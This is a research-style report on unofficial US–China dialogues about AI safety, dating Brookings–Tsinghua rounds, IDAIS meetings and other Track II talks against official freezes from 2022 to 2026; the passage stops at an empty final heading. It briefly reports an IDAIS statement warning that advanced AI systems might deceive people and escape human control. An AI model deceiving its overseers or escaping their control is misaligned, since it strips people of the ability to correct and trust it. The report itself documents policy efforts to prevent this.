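# Unofficial US–China Dialogues on AI Safety During Official Freezes

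## Official freezes and unofficial dialogues

Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety are private meetings where scientists, former officials and policy researchers from the two countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. They discuss its use in hacking or in making biological weapons, the loss of human control over AI systems, and the role AI should play in military command. Universities and think tanks run most of the dialogues. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have held their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since October 2023.

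Much of the interest in these meetings comes from the state of official relations. In August 2022 China broke off some official contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments opened talks on AI in May 2024 but did not hold a second session for more than two years. In 2025 the two countries fought a trade war. People who favour unofficial dialogue often argue that it continues when officials stop talking and can do some of the officials' work in the meantime. Testing that argument requires exact dates, because the official channels stopped at different times and for different reasons, and some never stopped.

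### Tracks, transfer, suspension and lapse

Diplomats number the tracks by who attends. Track I talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments. For example, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and also AI with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

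Track II dialogues are talks between non-officials, such as scholars, scientists, former officials and company staff, who cannot commit a government. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is one example. The NPR report *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (KPBS) describes their aim as building understanding and working toward recommendations that both sides could accept. Governments sometimes also use them as back channels or as a low-risk way to test reactions to an idea.

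In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside non-officials. The Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, is usually called Track 1.5, although many of the officers there plainly speak for their ministries. Gupta (2024) records in *US-China Relations* that the Pentagon's country director for China attended in late October 2023. Regular military talks were still suspended at the time.

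The difference between the tracks matters particularly in AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems, while governments hold the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. (Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS, and so has a stake in the subject.) A Track II meeting can therefore bring together the people who best understand a hazard without including anyone who could act on it for a state.

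Transfer occurs when an idea passes from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or negotiation. For example, Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council in 2022, says in the KPBS report that her side used Track II meetings to try out ideas for resuming military talks, then took those ideas into formal negotiation. A claim of transfer needs an idea, a setting, and an official who carried the idea out of that setting, and her account includes all three. By itself, similarity between a dialogue's recommendations and a later government text is much weaker evidence, since officials may have reached the same idea independently.

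Official channels can stop through suspension or lapse. A suspension is a halt that a government announces, with a date and a stated reason, and the other side can bargain over ending it. In a lapse, a channel stops meeting without an announcement. Observers can date a lapse only in hindsight, from the last session, and it leaves no declared grievance to address. China's measures of August 2022 were suspensions, while the official AI talks lapsed.

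### The list of 5 August 2022

China's measures came as a list of eight. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), uses the verb "canceling" for three military channels:

- the Theater Commanders Talk, between the heads of regional military commands;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual dialogue at the level of a US deputy assistant secretary;
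- the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese navy and air force discuss operational safety, and which had gone on regularly since 1998.

It uses "suspending" for five areas of cooperation:

- the repatriation of illegal immigrants;
- legal assistance in criminal matters;
- action against transnational crime;
- counternarcotics;
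- talks on climate change.

The scope of the three military items depends a little on the translation. The translation in *ITOW* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes the first as a phone call between theatre commanders and the other two as single meetings. On that reading, China cancelled three appointments but did not suspend the dialogues themselves. Later events support the broader reading that it did. Gupta treats both the policy talks and the maritime talks as suspended for fifteen months, until Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The freeze also went beyond the eight listed items, which do not mention contacts between defence ministers. Gupta counts those contacts among the things China agreed at Woodside to restore.

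AI is missing from the list because there was no official AI channel to stop. Biden and Xi first agreed to create one at Woodside, and it first met twenty-one months after the list came out. China had published a position paper on military AI in December 2021, but the two governments had no standing forum for comparing their views. AI might have come up in the defence policy talks, so cancelling them may have removed an indirect chance to discuss it. An unofficial AI dialogue that met in the autumn of 2022 was therefore doing something the two governments had not yet begun to do, rather than replacing a suspended official channel.

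### Official relations, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event | What it did to official talks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | China's countermeasures over Taiwan | China cancels three military channels and suspends five areas of cooperation |
| 14 November 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali | The leaders resume contact; the military channels stay shut |
| February 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | Xi refuses a call from Biden |
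| 15 November 2023 | Woodside summit | China agrees to resume military talks; both sides agree to hold AI talks |
| 14 May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | No second session follows |
| April 2025 | Tariffs peak at 145% (US) and 125% (Chinese) | Trade talks begin the next month |
| 12 May 2025 | Geneva truce | Each side cuts its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days |
| 9–10 October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth export controls; Trump threatens a further 100% tariff | Trade negotiators meet again within the month |
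| 30 October 2025 | Busan truce between Trump and Xi | Both sides hold back the October measures |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | The two presidents agree to start an official AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | Officials discuss AI |
| Late September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | The two presidents agree on a channel for AI incidents |

US–China relations fluctuated after August 2022. According to Gupta, the two presidents re-established a baseline of personal contact in Bali, only three months after the countermeasures. The balloon incident undid much of that. Gupta credits the recovery to the channel between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, who met in Vienna in May 2023. That summer, the US secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce visited Beijing, as did the climate envoy, John Kerry. By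 early November officials were discussing nuclear arms control, and on 14 November the two climate envoys issued a joint statement, so climate talks, one of the five suspended areas, had resumed before the Woodside summit.

This affects how much a meeting date can prove. A dialogue held in March 2023 took place near the low point in relations, but by October, when the first IDAIS met, relations were thawing and the two governments were preparing a presidential summit, although military talks had not resumed.

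The frozen dialogues resumed one at a time, sometimes in exchange for a concession. As part of the counternarcotics arrangement, Washington removed a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security from the Entity List, its register of foreign bodies subject to export restrictions. Gupta calls this the rarest of cases because the original reasons for the blacklisting had not changed. The maritime talks are also active again, and a working group met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

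The AI talks had no such history of announcement and bargaining, and neither government declared them over after the Geneva session. In May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, described a two-year freeze in which the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks. Xiao wrote in early September of more than two years without an official conversation. That is slightly too strong, because Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the subject reached the highest level at least once after Geneva. But the dialogue in which officials could work on AI risks between summits had stopped.

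### Why the trade war was not a general freeze

Official talks continued through the tariff dispute of 2025, unlike in the 2022 freeze over Taiwan. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October, and the presidents met in Busan at the end of that month. As the tariffs worsened, officials had more to negotiate. By September 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry was on its eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

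The trade war did not stop the AI talks either. They lapsed under Biden, when relations were comparatively good. Eight months had passed since the Geneva AI session when Trump took office in January 2025, and almost eleven by the tariff peak in April. The trade war may well have prolonged the lapse, but the two governments held five rounds of talks on tariffs and minerals in 2025 and could have discussed AI too. The Commerce Ministry described the September 2026 exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. The long gap looks more like the result of low priority, or reluctance on one or both sides, than of a general break in contact.

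The official talks resumed within the trade negotiations. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent suggested that they might begin within four to eight weeks, but aisafetychina noted that China did not confirm this timetable. The talks began after about eighteen weeks. Xinhua's account of the New York meeting covers AI in a single sentence. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the presidents then agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, a government-to-government line for warning the other side of a serious AI incident. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November 2026 and were preparing it under the trade consultation mechanism, which came out of the tariff dispute.

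This revival is recent and fairly limited. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in written statements from the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The two governments have also extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

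### Two separate questions

Only dated sessions, not an organiser's general assurance that contact continued, can show whether the unofficial dialogues met while official channels were shut. The answer may differ between the two periods. From August 2022 to November 2023, China had suspended military channels and no official AI channel existed. From May 2024 to September 2026, an official AI channel nominally existed but did not meet, and the trade war fell in the middle of this period. Xiao's essay mentions a growing number of Track II dialogues, but a few paragraphs later Xiao laments that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to engage directly. Both could be true if a handful of invitation-only series now account for more of a shrinking total, but a count of dialogues alone would miss the decline in direct contact.

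An official channel lets a government make commitments and gives the other side someone with authority to call when something goes wrong. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which runs its own Track II dialogues, told NPR in the KPBS report that such talks can "buy time" and prepare for new engagement. But he said they do not make up for a lack of leadership and need some support from both governments to work at all. If he is right, even monthly dialogues from May 2024 to September 2026 could not have replaced the official channel.

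## Meeting records from August 2022 to November 2023

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has probably left the fullest public record of any unofficial US–China series on AI. It had been running for almost three years when China announced its countermeasures over Taiwan. Its organisers number the rounds, so a slowdown can be detected even when a date is missing. The dialogue continued during the freeze, but its rounds were about a third less frequent than before. Its only meetings with firm dates in this period took place in the last fourteen weeks before the Woodside summit, when relations were already recovering.

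### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

In Brookings' 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, traced the idea to about 2018. Talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals at the time. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which persuaded many people that AI was advancing faster than they had assumed. Meserole worried that each country would see the other investing in military AI and invest more in response, until the build-up led to a conflict neither wanted. The two governments had little trust in each other and barely communicated on the subject. Meserole and his colleagues chose a two-country format because, in their reading of nuclear history, useful norms had started between two powers and then spread.

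Xiao Qian of CISS gave the Chinese account of how the dialogue began at the same event. In July 2019, CISS held a special session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked the centre's chair, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October.

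The founders started the dialogue during the first Trump administration, in the middle of an earlier tariff dispute, partly because official communication was poor. Its survival after relations worsened in 2022 is therefore less surprising than it would be for an academic exchange programme set up in the 1990s, when relations were better.

### Who attends, and what they do

A round usually has two or three sessions and between twenty and forty participants. CISS described the fifth, on 30 October 2021, as a video meeting in two parts. The experts first compared how each country defines key terms in military AI, then worked through five hypothetical scenarios in which autonomous systems made a crisis worse. At the sixth, on 7 April 2022, they discussed definitions of lethal autonomous weapons. They also used more scenarios to look for rules on using such weapons and for confidence-building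 measures, which reassure each side about the other's intentions. According to CISS (2022), they concluded that they had to agree on the rules before they could usefully discuss the measures. A third session covered how militaries should test AI systems before deploying them.

These are Track II meetings, but many participants are close to their governments. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese project team, works at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. His team also included retired senior colonels. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists the team's members, ending with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, chaired the American side in the early years. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defence in the Biden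 administration, later took over.

According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), the two think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. (Zhu here is Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS fellow, not Zhu Qichao.) The officials' presence brings the dialogue close to Track 1.5, although observers are there to listen and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

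### Eight rounds, one of them undated

CISS has published exact dates for seven of the first eight rounds, and for two meetings of a smaller group that works on terminology.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Days since the previous dated round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | – |
| Round 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | 114 |
| Round 3 | 31 October 2020 | Online | 260 |
| Round 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | 171 |
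| Round 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | 193 |
| Round 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | 159 |
| Round 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | – |
| Terminology group, first meeting | 10 August 2023 | Online | – |
| Terminology group, second meeting | 19 September 2023 | Online | – |
| Round 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | 540 |

The date and place of the seventh round are unknown. In its report on the terminology group's first meeting, CISS (2023) stated that seven rounds had taken place and that the experts had founded the group at the seventh. The round could have taken place before the freeze, in the four months between the sixth round and 5 August 2022, but that seems unlikely. The shortest gap between earlier rounds was 114 days, and even that gap would have put the seventh round at the very end of July. At the dialogue's usual six-month interval, it would have taken place in October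 2022, two months into the freeze.

The interim report that CISS published in April 2024 dates a tally of proposed glossary terms to February 2023, which is probably a misprint for February 2024, the date the same report gives for the ninth round. If the 2023 date were right, the terminology group would already have existed by then, and the seventh round would have taken place no later than that month. A February meeting would fit the dialogue's pattern, since the second and ninth rounds both met in Munich in February, when the city hosts its annual security conference. But the tally includes 25 terms with agreed joint interpretations, and at the terminology group's "first meeting" in August 2023 the experts were still holding a preliminary discussion of the table of contents.

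The terminology group met by video on 10 August 2023 to discuss the framework of a joint glossary. On 10 September, the Chinese experts held their own seminar to review the first seven rounds. The group met again by video on 19 September. According to CISS (2023), the experts went through 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists and settled part of the agenda for the next full round.

Ten days after the second video meeting, more than thirty people met in Milan for the eighth round. CISS (2023) listed three sessions, on terminology, military scenarios and the governance of AI. The scenarios now included large language models as well as drone swarms, and Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic, moderated that session. Kahl gave a speech. Experts from a Chinese military university and a former head of Pentagon policy were discussing weapons while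 their defence ministries had no regular talks, because the military channels that China had cancelled were still shut.

This is good evidence that the dialogue was working before Woodside, but it provides little information about the worst months, which were over by the summer of 2023. The public record contains at most one round, undated, for the first year of the freeze (August 2022 to August 2023).

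### The claim of two dialogues a year

Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng wrote in April 2024 that the teams had kept holding two dialogues per year "even during the lowest point of Sino-U.S. relations." However, the sixth round was in April 2022 and the eighth was the last before the end of 2023, so the teams held only three rounds in the two years that the freeze covered. Without a date for the seventh, it is unclear whether 2022 or 2023 had only one round.

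The gaps between rounds also grew longer. They averaged 179 days, or about six months, from the first round to the sixth, and 270 days, or about nine months, from the sixth to the eighth.

Counting the terminology group's video meetings as dialogues would support the claim by giving 2023 at least three, but these were working sessions on a glossary, and CISS does not count them as rounds. "Two dialogues per year" does fit as an average over the life of the project. Nine rounds took place in the four and a half years before the article appeared, which is exactly two a year, and the average has held up since, with CISS counting fourteen rounds by June 2026. But an average over several years cannot support a statement about the lowest point. Xiao and Zhu are also more guarded elsewhere in the article, writing that the discussions "progressed haltingly" because of strategic differences and declining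 trust.

The rounds became more frequent again after Woodside. The ninth met in Munich on 18 February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The tenth followed in Bali on 16–17 June, as CISS (2024) reported, and the eleventh in Venice on 7 October, according to a separate notice from CISS (2024). That made three rounds in under eight months, compared with one or two in the fifteen months of the freeze. The dialogue slowed during the freeze and sped up once the presidents had met, the opposite of what would be expected if unofficial talks filled in for official ones. Three or four intervals are too few to prove a rule, but on this record the dialogue seems to have moved with official relations.

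### Why IDAIS cannot count as continuity

IDAIS did not yet exist at the time of the 2022 freeze. FAR.AI, the research organisation where the Safe AI Forum started, dates the first IDAIS meeting to 31 October 2023 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and called for global action on AI safety. Biden and Xi met at Woodside fifteen days later.

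People who wanted talks on AI safety, as distinct from military AI, were still working out how to run them. On 31 October 2023, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers based on research into comparable events and their own experience. Fynn Heide helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, almost four months after the Woodside summit. IDAIS is evidence that a new unofficial channel could open during a thaw, while some official channels were still closed. Evidence of an IDAIS meeting continuing through bad relations does not appear until 2025.

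### Other talks in the same months

Besides the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, another unofficial series covered military AI. Its participants met in Thailand in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. A participant had proposed AI as a topic in about 2018. When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It then turned to testing and evaluation, and by May 2024 the American side hoped to finalise proposed standards.

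That much progress implies a lot of work between 2020 and 2024, some of it presumably during the freeze. But neither Shanahan nor the unnamed former official DefenseScoop interviewed gave the date of any meeting in 2022 or 2023. They also asked the outlet not to publish until the Thailand meeting ended, to "protect the process."

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that American AI companies had met Chinese experts in Geneva during 2023, without publicity. Like IDAIS, these meetings included people who build the most advanced systems, whom dialogues between security scholars can easily leave out. A list of meetings compiled from public announcements at the end of 2023 would have missed them. The meetings are evidence of contact during 2023, but they don't show that a series already running in August 2022 continued.

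Of the unofficial meetings with firm dates, the one closest to the low point in relations was on a related subject, the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, have run a Track II dialogue on the digital economy since 2019. Its fifth round met online on 20 December 2022 and 14 February 2023, according to Beijing Review's *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy*. The second session came ten days after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon and four months after Washington imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips. The participants still agreed on principles for data, financial services and semiconductors, and, given the political climate, recommended small, achievable steps.

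This is the clearest proof that a Track II meeting could go ahead in the worst weeks. Businesspeople as well as scholars took part. Beijing Review does not name AI among the meeting's subjects. AI reached the agenda at the next round, held in Suzhou on 9–10 December 2023, three weeks after Woodside. The consensus agreement from that round, published by NCUSCR (2024), includes advice on the open release of AI models.

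Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, also describes a "remarkable surge" of activity by Chinese think tanks in 2022 and 2023, but its dated examples all come from June 2023 or later: a closed-door seminar in Denver in June, a round table in Boston in July, and visits to Washington in November. Wu Shicun, a South China Sea specialist who went to Denver, said such deep and frank exchanges had been rare in recent years, so scholars may not have been meeting freely before then. CISS was also widening its contacts. On 24 October 2023 it discussed possible joint projects on AI with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation (CISS, 2023), though these talks were not between China and the United States.

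### What meeting records leave out

A dated notice is good evidence of who met, when, and what was on the agenda, but much weaker evidence of how the meeting went, because the organisers write it. Each of CISS's notices reports in-depth discussion and a shared wish to continue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who led the American project team, recalled that over seven years there had been meetings where "it feels like no progress is being made," followed by sudden improvements, but the notices don't show which meetings these were.

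Organisers also have no reason to announce a meeting they postponed or called off, and they number only the rounds that take place. There may have been a cancellation, a refused visa or a decision to wait for better relations in the eighteen months between the sixth round and the eighth, but the published series would look the same in each case.

Secrecy can also lead to an undercount of meetings. Brookings has written that both teams deliberately worked discreetly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to take up the subject themselves. The date of the seventh round may be missing only because nobody wanted publicity while relations were bad. The public record therefore gives a minimum number of meetings, and the true number for 2022–2023 could be quite a bit higher. An organiser's claim that talks never stopped may even be correct, but outsiders cannot check it.

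The pandemic makes the freeze harder to study. China quarantined arriving travellers until January 2023, so for the first five months after the Taiwan crisis, Chinese experts who attended meetings abroad faced isolation when they returned. The lack of in-person rounds in those months therefore cannot be attributed to the crisis. Some scholars travelled anyway. Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations at Peking University, wrote in November 2023 that he had visited the United States four times since February 2022. But a single prominent scholar can tolerate quarantine more easily than a team of fifteen, several of whom work for military institutions.

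Covid does not explain the slower pace well, however. The organisers had already moved online in 2020, and under the same travel rules they held four video rounds between October 2020 and April 2022, about six months apart. The freeze is an obvious candidate for what changed after April 2022, but the American side also changed its chair between the sixth and eighth rounds, and after two years of video calls the teams may have preferred to wait until they could meet in person.

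Knowing the date of the seventh round would help to choose between these explanations. If the teams met in February or March 2023, the dialogue took place when relations were at their lowest, and the most important part of Xiao and Zhu's claim is correct. If they met on schedule in October 2022, they then held no full round for almost a year, and the balloon crisis happened during that gap.

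## Meeting records from the 2025 trade war

Americans and Chinese attended unofficial meetings together in every phase of the trade war, and organisers published exact dates for most of them. AI was not always on the agenda. When tariffs peaked in April 2025, the in-person US–China meetings covered nuclear weapons, trade and general relations. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held no rounds from mid-February to mid-November.

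The table lists the main meetings by phase of the dispute. "Bilateral" means the participants were American and Chinese, even if an organisation from elsewhere helped arrange the meeting.

| Date | Meeting | Phase of the trade war | Participants | AI on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 February 2025 | Brookings–Tsinghua round 12, Munich | First tariffs | Bilateral | Yes |
| 28 February 2025 | China–US AI Track Two Dialogue, online | First tariffs | Bilateral | Yes |
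| 3 April 2025 | CISS–Carnegie dialogue, online | Tariffs rising fast | Bilateral | Yes, the only subject |
| April 2025 | Conference on AI safety research, Singapore | Near the peak | Multilateral | Yes, the only subject |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Strategic security dialogue, Jiaxing | Near the peak | Bilateral | No |
| 27 April 2025 | Shanghai Institutes–Carnegie dialogue, Shanghai | Near the peak | Bilateral | Not named |
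| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Geneva truce | Multilateral | Yes, the only subject |
| 15 October 2025 | CISS–Carnegie dialogue | Renewed escalation | Bilateral | No |
| 20–22 October 2025 | National Committee security dialogue, Guizhou | Renewed escalation | Bilateral | No, but cybersecurity was |
| 28–31 October 2025 | National Committee digital economy dialogue, Beijing | Busan truce reached during the meeting | Bilateral | Yes |
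| 15–16 November 2025 | Brookings–Tsinghua round 13, Dubai | Busan truce | Bilateral | Yes |
| 16–17 December 2025 | Strategic security dialogue, Beijing | Busan truce | Bilateral | Yes |
| 11–12 February 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua round 14, Munich | Busan truce | Bilateral | Yes |

### February to April 2025

The twelfth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue opened in Munich nine days after the first of Trump's new tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. The organisers had planned it before he took office. Kahl said at a Brookings webinar on 10 January, ten days before the inauguration, that the round would meet alongside the Munich Security Conference (Brookings, 2025). The meeting therefore shows that neither side cancelled an existing plan when the tariffs began, but not that they would have arranged a new one.

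Nearly forty people took part in the dialogue, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). The experts compared their understanding of more than twenty terms, including "catastrophic risks" and "existential risks", and discussed how to sort AI risks into levels. In a simulation exercise, they examined how AI is used in command and decision-making systems. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), described China's AI industry over dinner and took questions.

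Xue was also in the Chinese delegation to another bilateral dialogue, which met by video two weeks later. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a Beijing organisation for unofficial diplomacy, runs it with an American group led by Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former research chief, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. A senior vice president of the technology company Baidu also took part. Participants discussed current risks in AI governance, but CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) gives few details beyond a shared wish to continue. The group had last met in August 2024, also by video, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

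On 3 April, the day after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, CISS held a video dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. One session covered cooperation and competition between the two countries on AI, and the other covered the spread of AI in developing countries. CISS (2025) reported that the participants agreed on the need for closer coordination on safety standards. They also discussed a global system to monitor the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

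Three of the Chinese participants, Xiao Qian, Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying, were on the team list that CISS had published a year earlier for the Brookings dialogue. Members of that team were therefore still discussing AI with American specialists seven weeks after the Munich round, though outside the Brookings dialogue.

Two bilateral dialogues took place in person in China later in April, even though tariffs were at their peak and trade negotiators had not yet begun to meet. In Jiaxing, near Shanghai, four former American officials discussed nuclear strategy and crisis management with Chinese experts. The Americans included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO. The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), a Hong Kong organisation, helped arrange the meeting. AI is not among the five topics listed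 in CUSEF's *The 2nd China-U.S. Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue Held* (2025).

Two days after the Jiaxing meeting, Carnegie's China centre met the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) in Shanghai. SIIS (2025) listed the topics as bilateral relations, China's regional relations, and economic and technological competition. AI may well have come up under the last topic, but the organisers did not mention it.

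A multilateral conference in Singapore that month was entirely about AI safety. More than 100 experts from eleven countries contributed to a shared list of research priorities, which covered assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that behave as their designers intend, and monitoring systems and intervening when they don't. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials described the results but not what the American and Chinese participants said to each other. The conference is good evidence that researchers from both countries could still work on the same document near the tariff peak, but much weaker evidence of a dialogue between the two countries.

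### IDAIS in Shanghai

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July, ten weeks into the Geneva truce. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the aisafetychina newsletter, described it as a dialogue led by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The meeting was therefore multilateral, although Americans and Chinese were central to it.

The participants issued a statement warning that advanced AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Canadian pioneers of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who advises the company xAI, signed, as did a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. (Concordia is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive took part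 and signed too.)

Fu Ying and Xue Lan also signed the statement. Both had attended the Brookings–Tsinghua round in Munich in February, so senior Chinese participants in that dialogue were meeting Western AI experts in the middle of its nine-month gap.

IDAIS met just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, which opened in Shanghai on 26 July and drew many of the same people. CISS, I-AIIG, Carnegie, Concordia and two Oxford research groups used the occasion to hold a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants came from four continents, so this was again a multilateral meeting. CPIFA was represented at a Tsinghua forum at the conference. I-AIIG reported that a speaker there said CPIFA was ready to organise more expert dialogues, but the speaker did not announce a date.

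An IDAIS meeting brought scientists to China in July 2025, during the trade war. Trade negotiators had by then been holding talks for more than two months, so the meeting does not show that IDAIS could have done this at the height of the dispute. IDAIS also met less often than before. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists two meetings in 2024, in Beijing and Venice, one in 2025, and one in 2026, in London. The trade war may have had little to do with the drop, since IDAIS met no more often in 2026, when relations were better.

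### October 2025

Three bilateral dialogues took place in the three weeks after the truce came under strain on 9–10 October.

CISS and Carnegie were the first to meet, on 15 October. In April they had discussed only AI, but this time their four subjects were the global trade system, US–China trade policy, India, and groupings such as BRICS, according to CISS (2025). The organisers may have chosen trade because it was more urgent, or they may simply rotate their topics. Either way, a series that discussed AI in one session cannot be counted as an AI dialogue for the whole year.

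The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its fifteenth annual security dialogue with the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies on 20–22 October in Guizhou, in south-west China. Former officials and experts discussed military relations, Taiwan, the South China Sea, maritime security and cybersecurity. The committee says the Americans then met Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and representatives of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing. Chinese ministries evidently still received American visitors despite the escalation. But AI is not among the listed subjects, so the meeting is not evidence that unofficial talks on AI continued.

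The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' digital economy dialogue met in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025 and covered AI, semiconductors and wireless networks. Participants called existing official contact on digital issues inadequate and asked the two governments to begin talks on AI safety. The dialogue began during the escalation and ended during the truce that followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan on 30 October. The Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) places the Busan meeting on the dialogue's final day, but it also lists the dialogue as ending on 31 October, a day later.

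This series kept to its usual pace. Its previous rounds were in December 2023 and October 2024, and AI was already on the agenda in 2024, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). Its participants include business figures and semiconductor specialists, and they give more attention to trade and technology policy than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams do. But it is the best example of a bilateral dialogue covering AI that met on schedule in 2025.

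### After the Busan truce

The thirteenth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue met in Dubai on 15–16 November, sixteen days after the Busan summit. More than thirty people attended. The teams mostly discussed a framework for ranking AI risks, which they had started to discuss in Munich, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked through two scenarios, one on non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima a year earlier.

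The US–China Hong Kong Forum opened on the last day of the Dubai round, with AI as one of its three themes, according to CUSEF's *U.S.-China Hong Kong Forum 2025*. In December, the four former American officials who had met in Jiaxing went to Beijing for the next meeting of their security dialogue. This time the agenda included AI's effect on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025). The truce may have made AI easier to discuss, or AI may have become harder to leave out of a discussion of nuclear risk.

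More than forty people attended round fourteen in Munich on 11–12 February 2026. CISS (2026) reported that they were still clarifying terms related to loss of control and ranking risks. They also discussed nuclear and biological security, and ways to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. The teams did not have to start again after the nine-month gap, but a task they had begun in February 2025 was still unfinished.

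### Intervals between rounds nine and fourteen

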